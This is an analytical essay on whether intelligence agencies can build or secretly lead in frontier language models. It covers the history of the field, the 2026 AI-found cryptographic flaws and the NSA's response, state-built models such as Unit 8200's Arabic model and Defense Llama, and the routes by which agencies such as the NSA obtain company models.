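If "national security" appears 1,000 times in a collection and "national security agency" appears 200 times, the model gives "agency" a 20% probability of being the next word. Pretraining today also consists of predicting the next word, but with a neural network instead of a table of counts. An NSA contractor therefore contributed to the early development of language models, but through published papers that anyone could use.

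From the late 1980s DARPA required the research groups it funded to test their systems on the same data, and NIST scored the results. DARPA also helped set up a consortium in 1992 to distribute speech and text collections. Researchers could now compare methods, and statistical ones performed best. Companies then applied these methods at a scale that no agency programme had attempted. Google launched its translation service in 2006, and a year later its researchers described a language model based on counts of word sequences. It was trained on two trillion tokens, as many as Meta later used for Llama 2. In 2017, when the state was one of many customers for language technology, Google researchers also invented the transformer, which they tested first on translation.

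### Who pays for American research

National statistics show the same shift. The federal government funded 67% of US research and development in 1964, at the height of the space race, according to the National Science Foundation's *National Patterns of R&D Resources*. Its share fell to about 25% by 2000, recovered somewhat around 2010 and was about 18% in 2022.

The federal share fell mainly because companies spent so much more. The government still provided roughly $160 billion in 2022, and it pays for about 40% of basic research, which has no immediate application, whereas companies spend most of their money on developing products. Agencies can therefore still draw on a large base of public science for new ideas. But a frontier model also takes a great deal of expensive engineering, and companies now pay for most engineering of that kind.

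### What a secret lead needs

GCHQ and the NSA had very few competitors in cryptography in the early 1970s. Diffie had to travel around the United States to find people willing to discuss the subject, and learned much of it from a history book. An agency with a hundred good cryptographers might have employed more of them than all the world's universities together. Machine learning has many more researchers outside the agencies. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. If an agency makes a discovery, someone outside is likely to make the same one soon.

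Cocks's discovery also cost almost nothing. It needed no equipment, and GCHQ could have hidden the salaries of everyone involved in any part of its budget. For a short time, language models were nearly as cheap to develop. Google trained its larger 2017 transformer on eight chips in three and a half days, or 672 chip-hours. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 470 million hours on much faster chips. An agency could easily have matched Google's equipment in 2017, and it could have afforded to take the lead if its staff had thought of the transformer first and understood how important it would become.

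A government can keep a secret lead even in an expensive technology, as the US did with spy satellites. In August 1960, after more than a dozen failures, the CIA and the US Air Force recovered the first photographs from a satellite in their Corona programme. Later Corona cameras could make out objects about two metres across, while the first Landsat, a civilian satellite launched in 1972, had a resolution of about 80 metres. The government did not declassify Corona until 1995. It kept its lead because Lockheed, Kodak and the other contractors had almost no other buyers for such pictures. The lead shrank when companies found other customers, and by 1999 an American firm was selling satellite images with a resolution of about one metre.

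The most important difference from Corona seems to be that frontier models have had a mass market from the start, and a secret project would get none of the revenue. Corona had no commercial market to compete with, but a state would find it much harder to outspend one that is growing several-fold each year.

Finally, it helped GCHQ that one person could hold the whole idea in mind. The same is true of some AI research. An agency mathematician could still find a much better way to train models, and a short note might be enough to describe it. If the idea made training ten times as efficient, the 100-day run that $9 billion might buy, about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, would achieve as much as a run of 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP without it. That is about twice the largest run expected in December 2026 if the trend of fivefold growth a year has continued.

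At that rate of growth, the companies would catch up with a twofold lead in about five months, even if they never discovered the idea:

ln 2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years

GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted for years because nobody outside the agency was improving on the older methods nearly as fast as AI companies now improve language models. An agency with a secret technique for language models would also have to prove it in large experiments, and companies run far more of those. Such a technique is quite plausible, but it would not by itself produce a lasting secret lead.

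### What a few famous cases can support

Nobody can use the famous secret projects to calculate how often secret projects succeed, because governments like to declassify successes and historians like to write about them, while most failures stay secret. Suppose agencies began 100 secret research projects and ten gained a real lead. If governments later disclosed five of the ten successes and five of the 90 failures, half of the publicly known projects would be successes, even though only one in ten of all the projects had succeeded.

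Other successes may still be secret, and their absence would bias the record in the opposite direction, against the agencies. Former NSA officials have suggested that the NSA thought of public-key cryptography before Ellis did, but no released document confirms this. Outsiders can't measure how far the two biases offset each other. The Manhattan Project, the state's best-known success, is not much help either, because it was a national wartime effort rather than the work of an intelligence agency.

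Leaks give a less flattering picture, because the agencies did not choose what came out. The NSA spent more than $1 billion on Trailblazer, a system for analysing communications, before abandoning it in 2006, and journalists and whistleblowers made the failure public. In January 2014 The Washington Post used documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to describe the agency's attempt to build a quantum computer. Such a machine would break much of today's public-key cryptography, so the NSA had a strong reason to want it first. The documents described a $79.7 million research programme and suggested that the agency was not ahead of the leading public laboratories.

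Quantum computing is a fair test of this account, which is based on cryptography and satellites. The research is expensive, many outside experts work on it, and companies and several governments pay for it. We would therefore not expect the NSA to have a secret lead, and the documents do not show one. This is only one more case, from more than a decade ago. The reasons behind the known leads are better evidence than the number of leads, because we can check whether those reasons apply to AI.

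### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to make discoveries in codebreaking, where the NSA had held its longest leads. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks that Anthropic's researchers found in July using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked against versions of AES, the successor to DES, with fewer rounds than the real cipher. Neither affected systems in use. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), outsiders can check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, but the AES result is harder to verify. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who welcomed the prospect of a "massive new public cryptanalysis capability". The largest such capabilities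 had probably all been secret until then.

The companies did not publish their most serious findings. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the press release, which credits frontier AI companies with disclosing "recent discoveries" that affect some cryptography now in use. The NSA and two other government offices added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto). A cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

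Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws come from the mathematics behind the methods, so they "have always existed", but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates. They also brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

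The statement does not name the affected methods. The New York Times reported that the flaw concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that protects much web traffic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), which summarises that report, Anthropic found the flaw in October and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. The flaw affects one version of the method and can be exploited without a quantum computer, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). A flaw is much easier to find once a researcher knows it exists, so OpenAI's result does not establish that a second company could have made the discovery alone.

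*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, is the fullest account of the AI companies' contacts with the government. Private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

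Reuters was more definite about the pause. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post's reprint of the Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google reportedly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and whether to require that it see any significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about codebreaking.

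The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The denial and the reports can both be true, because a company could stop its codebreaking research while still developing its models at full speed. In the same statement, the NSA described the companies as "building the most consequential technology of this era" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026).

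The NSA has tried before to get an early look at outside research. Around 1980, when university cryptography was growing, it persuaded many American academics to voluntarily send it their papers before publication. The arrangement had little effect and gradually lapsed. In the 1970s the NSA had been able to keep differential cryptanalysis secret by asking one company, but in 2026 it had to deal with at least three. Chinese labs, which it could not ask, were some months behind those companies.

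These events show that AI companies can now find weaknesses in widely used cryptography without the NSA's help, and that the agency takes their results seriously. They do not show that the companies know more than the NSA, because only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew about the flaw, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The NSA would want a pause either way, to keep the discovery from China if the flaw was new to the agency, or to protect a method it might be using if it was not. In both cases, it would also have a reason to warn the public once several companies could find the flaw.

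*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) argues that the NSA did know of the attack. In 2015 the agency removed the common 256-bit elliptic curve P-256 from its list of approved methods and kept only the stronger P-384. It also advised suppliers who still used the older RSA method not to spend much on switching to elliptic curves. The best published general attack needs about 2^128 steps against a 256-bit curve and 2^192 against a 384-bit one, so a secret shortcut might make the smaller curve breakable and leave the larger one safe. The argument resembles the one about DES, where the NSA's design choices did reflect an attack that outsiders had not yet found.

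Part of this has a more ordinary explanation. The NSA used to approve weaker settings for secret material and stronger ones for top-secret material, and in 2015 it moved everything to the stronger level. It dropped the 128-bit version of AES at the same time, and nobody takes that as evidence of a secret attack on AES. But Wang reasonably replies that the agency kept accepting RSA at a strength comparable to P-256. The NSA said it did so because old systems were lasting longer than it had planned. Wang's theory is possible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

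If the NSA did find the flaw first, the public may not learn of it for a long time. GCHQ waited 24 years to disclose Cocks's work. With the same delay, a discovery from 2015 would become public in 2039.

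## Language models that state bodies have built

Governments have backed dozens of language models, but very few of the known ones come from intelligence agencies, which disclose little about them. Civilian programmes often publish their chip counts and sometimes their model weights, so they show more clearly what public money can buy.

### What came of the CIA's plan

Martin and Manson's *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* (2023), which Bloomberg published on 26 September 2023, quotes Randy Nixon, who ran the CIA's Open-Source Enterprise division. Nixon described a tool that would help analysts in all eighteen US intelligence agencies search public information, see where it came from and eventually ask questions about it. The CIA would not say which model the tool would use. The Kingfisher executives instead traced the CIA's plan for its own model to a Bloomberg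 interview with Nand Mulchandani on the same day.

The tool was apparently Osiris. By May 2024 thousands of analysts were using it to summarise public and commercially available material (Bajak, 2024, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*). Mulchandani said it ran on several models from commercial providers, which he declined to name. The CIA had therefore built an application and left the training to companies. In a longer interview (Bajak, 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*), Mulchandani said the agency was evaluating or using nearly all the leading models, both commercial and open source. The agency did not want to commit to one supplier because the models kept overtaking one another.

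Osiris was the only large CIA language-model project that the agency had disclosed by then. Others were secret, and one of them could have involved training a model. But the CIA's later statements also suggest that it was a customer of AI companies. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and his solution was to buy from more companies. An agency with a strong model of its own could have relied on that model instead.

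The claim that agencies had generative AI three years before ChatGPT rests on a contractor's work. In 2019 Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley firm, analysed Chinese fentanyl trafficking for the Defense Intelligence Agency in an operation called Sable Spear, and used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which could write fluent paragraphs, in February of that year. The operation therefore does not show that the agency had a secret lead, only that it was an early user of a technology that outsiders were already publishing.

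### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Israel's Unit 8200 has gone further in building a language model than any other intelligence agency is publicly known to have. Three security sources confirmed that it has trained a large language model on intercepted conversations, according to *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. An intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already described the project in a little-noticed public lecture in 2024.

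The military formed a team to explore generative AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or to let the unit run the model on an offline network. Models at the time also couldn't handle the spoken Arabic dialects in the intercepts, though they could handle formal written Arabic. Everyday phone calls with no intelligence value were useful for training because transcripts of spoken Arabic hardly exist online.

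The team made little progress until the Gaza war began in October 2023 and the military called up reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source said they brought knowledge previously "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. The call-up let Israel avoid, at least temporarily, the pay and recruitment problems that hold back the NSA. The United States has no comparable way to order lab researchers into an agency without a draft.

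One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it from surveillance. That is about 133 billion tokens, or somewhat more, since many models split Arabic words into more tokens than English ones. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many.

The investigation did not establish the model's size, the number of chips or whether the unit started from an existing model. A standard approximation gives an idea of the computing involved:

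training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in total. If the model had 70 billion weights and saw each token once, the run would need:

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.33 × 10^11 ≈ 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP

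At 30% utilisation, 256 H100s could do that in under nine days. Grok 4 took roughly 9,000 times as much computing.

However, the data alone would not be enough to train a strong 70-billion-weight model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a developer with a fixed computing budget should use about 20 tokens for every weight. By that rule, 133 billion tokens suit a model with fewer than seven billion weights, which would be small even by 2023 standards. The unit therefore probably added a lot of ordinary text or started from an existing open-weight model.

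The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether anyone had used it in operations. No public test compares it with a company's model. It could well have understood Palestinian phone calls better than GPT-4 did, while being much worse at almost everything else.

The Israeli military has also built simpler tools. Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes Genie, a chatbot on the military's closed internal network that retrieves operational information for commanders, and reports that all of the military's command centres had it within a month of its launch. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* presents such in-house development as an alternative to American agencies' reliance on commercial clouds. Its main example is Lohem, a system that managed the planning of recent strikes. An army can benefit from such systems even if they contain nothing close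 to a frontier language model.

Israel was still planning a national model in November 2026. The head of its national AI directorate presented a plan to keep electricity, water and hospitals from depending on foreign companies, according to Walla's *מדינה שלא שולטת ב-AI שלה לא שולטת בעצמה* (2026). The plan is only weak evidence that the military had no strong general model to share, since the military might have refused to share one.

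### Defense Llama

In a Lexington Institute essay, executives at the contractor Kingfisher advised US intelligence agencies against building on an open-weight model, arguing that simply scaling up Llama 2 or something similar would not meet the agencies' needs. A year later, another contractor, Scale AI, fine-tuned an open-weight model, which is cheaper than scaling one up.

Scale AI announced Defense Llama in November 2024. The company had adapted Meta's Llama 3 for work such as planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses, and offered the adapted model only inside controlled government systems, according to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024). Officials were already using the model, in some cases for real operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024).

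Meta's terms prohibited military use until 4 November, when the company announced a change on the same day that Scale AI revealed Defense Llama, according to The Intercept (2024). Meta must therefore have privately allowed Scale AI's earlier work on the model, or Scale AI did that work without permission. In either case, the American military's best-known "own" model depended on Meta both to train the underlying model and to license its use.

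Scale AI used version 3.0 of Llama. The largest model in that release had 70 billion weights, and its pretraining, which Meta paid for, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the approximation above. Scale AI's fine-tuning would have added very little compute. By November 2024 the model was much less capable overall than OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta had released a larger Llama in July.

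Fine-tuning did not make the model a reliable military adviser either. Scale AI's advertising showed it answering a question about which bombs to use against a building, and weapons experts told The Intercept that the answer was worthless. One example cannot establish how the model performed in use, but companies usually advertise answers they think are good.

### How Chinese agencies use company models

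Chinese military researchers began with the same American model family. In a June 2024 paper, which Reuters reported on that November, researchers from several institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described a model called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could gather intelligence and answer questions about operations. They reported that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured performance. A model that small was much less capable than GPT-4 overall. Meta said the use was unauthorised.

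The Chinese military has since turned mainly to domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown an autonomous military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. A US official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in the procurement records of the military and its affiliates. Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, concluded in June 2025 that the military and its contractors had probably adapted Chinese and foreign models for intelligence work.

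A tender shows what an office wanted to buy, but not what it received or how well the product worked. There is even less public evidence about the Ministry of State Security. But in the known cases, Chinese state bodies have adapted models that companies trained, as American agencies have. The Chinese agencies have one advantage, which is that many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. An agency can therefore run a domestic model that is nearly as good as the best on a closed network without negotiating with its developer. The NSA can do the same with American open-weight models, but these are further behind the best American models.

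The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an institute backed by China's science ministry and the Beijing city government, has also trained very large models itself. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That made it the largest model in the world by number of weights. Its developers trained it on 4.9 terabytes of text and images.

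Wu Dao's count of 1.75 trillion weights is misleading because it was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. Training it therefore took much less computing than training a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token. Few outsiders could use Wu Dao or compare it thoroughly with GPT-3. Its leader, Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, also co-founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which went on to develop models that people did use. The state helped start work that companies then continued, much as happened with earlier technologies.

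### The Energy Department's laboratories

The US Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and staff who can keep thousands of chips working together. Some also design nuclear weapons, so they are used to secrecy. If any part of the US government could train a frontier model without a company's help, it would probably be these laboratories.

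In 2023 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested how to train a model with a trillion weights on 3,072 processors of the lab's Frontier supercomputer. They reached about 32% of the hardware's peak speed, which is within the normal range for AI companies, but they ran the training only long enough to measure its speed and did not produce a finished model. Argonne National Laboratory planned a scientific model with up to a trillion weights, which Intel, the chip supplier for Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, announced in 2023. The first general AuroraGPT models that Argonne described had only about seven billion weights.

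Scientific computing also leaves the laboratories little machine time for a long training run, because hundreds of research teams share each supercomputer. Many of their simulations need 64-bit precision, which language models don't require, so the laboratories have bought somewhat different machines from the ones AI companies want.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, may change this. It aims to connect the laboratories' computers, scientific data and instruments in one platform, and to use that platform to train AI models and agents for research. The Energy Department committed more than $320 million to early work, including a consortium to build scientific models. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every five days in the second quarter of 2026. The department also signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, including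 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The hardware plans are much bigger. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that Nvidia and Oracle would build at Argonne. If one team had all of it for 100 days, with the same 40% utilisation assumed for the $9 billion cluster, the result would be:

100,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

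That is about one and a half times the size of Grok 4's training run. Solstice would therefore be an exception among government machines, which are otherwise too small to train recent frontier models. But the plan relies on company investment and shared use, so the government could not simply take the whole machine for a training run. The order's stated purpose is scientific discovery in areas such as fusion and new materials, and a model can be very good at those without competing with ChatGPT. The laboratories have not released a general-purpose model near the frontier.

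### Sovereign models

Other governments have funded "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country can run and control at home. The fullest count is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It listed 185 government-backed projects by June 2026. About a third involved models, and 21 involved training a below-frontier model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

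Most governments adapt an existing model rather than train their own. Of the 25 projects that disclosed which model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects named a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company, so about half of these projects had American help. The share without a disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% in April 2026 to 37%, but a government that trains its own model on Nvidia chips still depends on an American supplier.

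Abu Dhabi's government came closest to the frontier with a model trained from scratch. In September 2023, its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens of mostly web text, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. The approximation gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a little under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Falcon was the largest open-weight model at the time, and its developers placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The institute did not try to keep up as training runs grew, and its main releases in 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion weights.

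Switzerland's Apertus is a better test of what a public institution can do under strict rules. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips and about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

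Apertus's developers also left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even when the text came from copies made before the objection. During pretraining, they skipped a small share of tokens when scoring the model's predictions, to make it less likely to learn long passages word for word. American intelligence lawyers would probably welcome both measures, and Apertus shows that a developer can apply them to trillions of tokens. In its developers' tests, the base model was about as good at general language tasks as a Llama model of the same size from July 2024. It was worse than good open-weight models at mathematics and programming, and far behind GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month before Apertus.

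South Korea pays companies to compete. SK Telecom led the consortium that built A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active for each token. CNAS reports that the consortium used about ten trillion tokens and between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for roughly 73 days. Counting only the active weights, the approximation gives:

6 × 3.3 × 10^10 × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

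The government provided grants and data for A.X K1, but SK Telecom obtained the chips itself, so calling the model state-built overstates the government's role. Training it still took only about 1/250 of the computing used for Grok 4.

The Korean programme also had to decide what "from scratch" means. In January 2026 it dropped a team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that the component was standard and that the core model was its own. A security agency might also rule out components trained by others, because it cannot easily tell what someone else has trained a network to do.

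| Model | Builder and starting point | Computing | Training data | Compared with the best company models of its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osiris, in use by 2024 | CIA application running on several companies' models | Not public | Companies' own; the tool searches public and purchased material | Depended on commercial models |
| Unit 8200's Arabic model, in training in 2024 | Israeli military; starting point not public | Not public | About 100 billion words of Arabic, partly intercepts | No public test; probably far behind in general ability |
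| Defense Llama, 2024 | Scale AI, from Meta's Llama 3 | At most about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Meta's pretraining; tuning not public | Doctrine, humanitarian law and military guidelines, added to Meta's data | Behind o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Chinese military and other researchers, from an early Llama | Roughly 10^23 FLOP for Meta's pretraining; tuning not public | About 100,000 military dialogues, added to Meta's data | Far behind GPT-4o |
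| Falcon 180B, 2023 | Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, from scratch | Up to 4,096 A100s; about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text | Behind GPT-4, with under a fifth of its compute |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre, from scratch | Up to 4,096 GH200s; about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 trillion tokens of public text | Far behind GPT-5 |
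| A.X K1, around January 2026 | SK Telecom consortium with state grants, from scratch | 1,024 to 1,536 H200s; about 2 × 10^24 FLOP | About 10 trillion tokens, including synthetic data | Behind the leading American models, with about 1/250 of Grok 4's compute |

No publicly known model built by a state body has reached the frontier of general ability. Falcon 180B came closest among those that outsiders could test properly, and the gap in training compute has grown since. Falcon used nearly a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 in 2023, while Apertus used about a 75th as much as Grok 4 in 2025. Falcon and Apertus came from different countries with different aims. Newer methods also get more ability from each operation, so the gap in usefulness is smaller than the gap in compute. Still, Apertus used less than a third of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 more than two years earlier.

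The table shows that governments have been able to train respectable models from scratch for several years, but that so far they have not spent what a leading model would cost. It does not show the best they could do, because few of them tried to match the leaders. Switzerland, for example, wanted an open model that respected its laws, and South Korea wanted a domestic industry. The table also omits secret models.

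### Where a weaker model is worth having

An agency may sensibly prefer a weaker model for work that companies neglect, such as processing the dialects in Unit 8200's intercepts or analyzing satellite imagery. In December 2023 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked for proposals for a new kind of model that would extract precise information from its images in response to spoken or written requests. Its director of innovation, Mark Munsell, told Bajak that existing generative models "don't understand the basics of geography". Company models have since become much better at interpreting images, but they have been trained on few of the agency's classified ones.

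A small model also needs relatively little computing to process large volumes of routine material. Reading or producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a seven-billion-weight model needs 1.4 × 10^13 operations for every thousand tokens. At 30% utilisation, one H100 could process a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, in 13 hours. A model with 50 times as many active weights would need 50 times as much computing for the same text. Agencies that are short of classified chips can use the small model to sort messages and pass only the few interesting ones to a stronger model.

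Unit 8200 already uses smaller models to transcribe and translate spoken Arabic, and commanders in the West Bank can search the results without knowing the language. Sources told +972 Magazine that these tools had greatly increased arrests, and several said a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone. A model can therefore be very effective for an agency even if it is wrong fairly often, which is a serious danger to people who are wrongly suspected.

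A further reason is control, since an agency that holds the weights can retrain a model when conditions change and hire a different contractor to maintain it. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* compares this to owning the technical data for a helicopter, without which only the manufacturer can service it properly. It also notes that modified open models have done very well on some narrow tasks, and that open models led on most measures of search by meaning instead of exact words. An agency can get all these benefits from an open-weight model without pretraining anything.

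The advantage may not last, because general models keep improving and staff will want the better tool. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) supports government-built AI but warns that it must be competitive with private options or risk irrelevance. The US Air Force ran its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, on open-weight models from June 2024 and shut it down at the end of 2025, after the Pentagon had launched a service with Google's Gemini. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the military was deploying frontier models tuned for its own use. If companies will tune their best models for the military, familiarity with military language is not enough reason to build a separate one.

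## How agencies obtain frontier models from companies

Without training a frontier model itself, an agency can use one through a service the company runs, have a copy installed inside a classified network, test a model before release, or download an open-weight model. Its dependence on the company varies with who holds the weights, who can change the model and who can cut off access.

### From a company's servers to a downloaded file

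The simplest route is a service run by the developer or its cloud partner. An official sends a question to the provider's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The weights never leave those servers. GPT-5.6 became available to federal customers this way in August 2026, a month after its public release, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform also gives staff a company model on secure servers, but only for unclassified work. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that more than a million people have signed on.

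A company that hosts a model for an agency can replace the model, tighten its filters, retire a version or suspend the account. A contract can forbid some of this, but if the company breaks it, the agency has a legal claim but still no working model that day.

To use a model with secret material, agencies generally need a copy of it inside a classified network. The developer gives the finished weights to the cloud company that runs the network, usually Amazon, whose cleared staff install them. Another contractor often supplies the software that analysts use. In Anthropic's 2024 arrangement, that contractor was Palantir, a data analysis company whose platform was cleared for material up to "secret". Scientific American reported that this made Claude, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems. Microsoft might dispute that, because it told Bloomberg in May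 2024 that it had put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies, though the agencies had not yet approved it for use.

Once a copy of a model is running on a sealed network, the company that made it has little control over it. An Anthropic executive wrote in a court statement that company staff cannot log into a military system to modify a model (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). The agency usually cannot change the weights either, because its licence covers using the model but not retraining it, so it has to ask the company for a custom version. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier company to make custom models for national security customers.

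Early access for testing lets officials examine a model before other customers get it. The weights normally stay with the company, which can change the model in response to the results. The agency learns about upcoming capabilities and can prepare its defences, but permission to test the model does not include permission to use it in operations.

Only open weights give an agency full possession of a model. The agency can copy the weights onto its own classified machines, retrain the model and keep it forever. Scale AI, for example, adapted Llama for the military. But even the best open models trail the frontier, by less than a year according to Semafor in June 2026. Their developers also have no contractual obligation to keep releasing new ones.

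| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can alter the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run service | The developer or its cloud partner | The developer, at any time | The developer, or a government that orders it to |
| Copy on a classified network | Usually a cloud contractor, inside a secure site | The developer, through new versions that the agency accepts | Nobody from outside, but the developer can withhold new versions |
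| Early access for testing | Usually the developer | The developer | The developer; access may end with the test |
| Open weights | The agency | The agency | Nobody, but the developer can stop releasing new models |

### Mythos at the NSA

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small number of government agencies, banks and other firms in the United States and Britain received it, and the NSA was one of the users.

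The NSA used the model mainly to test the defences of American military networks and to look for possible weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials called this use "experimental". Semafor had reported in June that the NSA was using the model for hacking. Finding a weakness is only the first step in breaking into a network, and the public accounts do not establish that the NSA has broken into a foreign one with the model's help.

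The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had banned Anthropic's products a few weeks before Mythos appeared. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos anyway. A senior official who had recently left the government said that stopping would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

By May, Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract to keep supplying the NSA with the model. Officials told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the contract would bar use of the model on Americans' data and omit a clause allowing "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded. The spy agencies did not mind the restriction, since the law already prevents them from gathering intelligence inside the United States and limits what they may collect on Americans abroad. Officials described these terms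 before the contract was signed, so the final version may differ. If the model runs on a classified network, Anthropic cannot check that analysts obey the restriction and must trust the NSA's own lawyers and overseers.

The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not include the NSA at that point, so the agency needed a separate deal before it could use OpenAI's models. An agency can therefore wait months for one of the most important models, even if it wants "access to all the models", as NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba put it in August. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA was using or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

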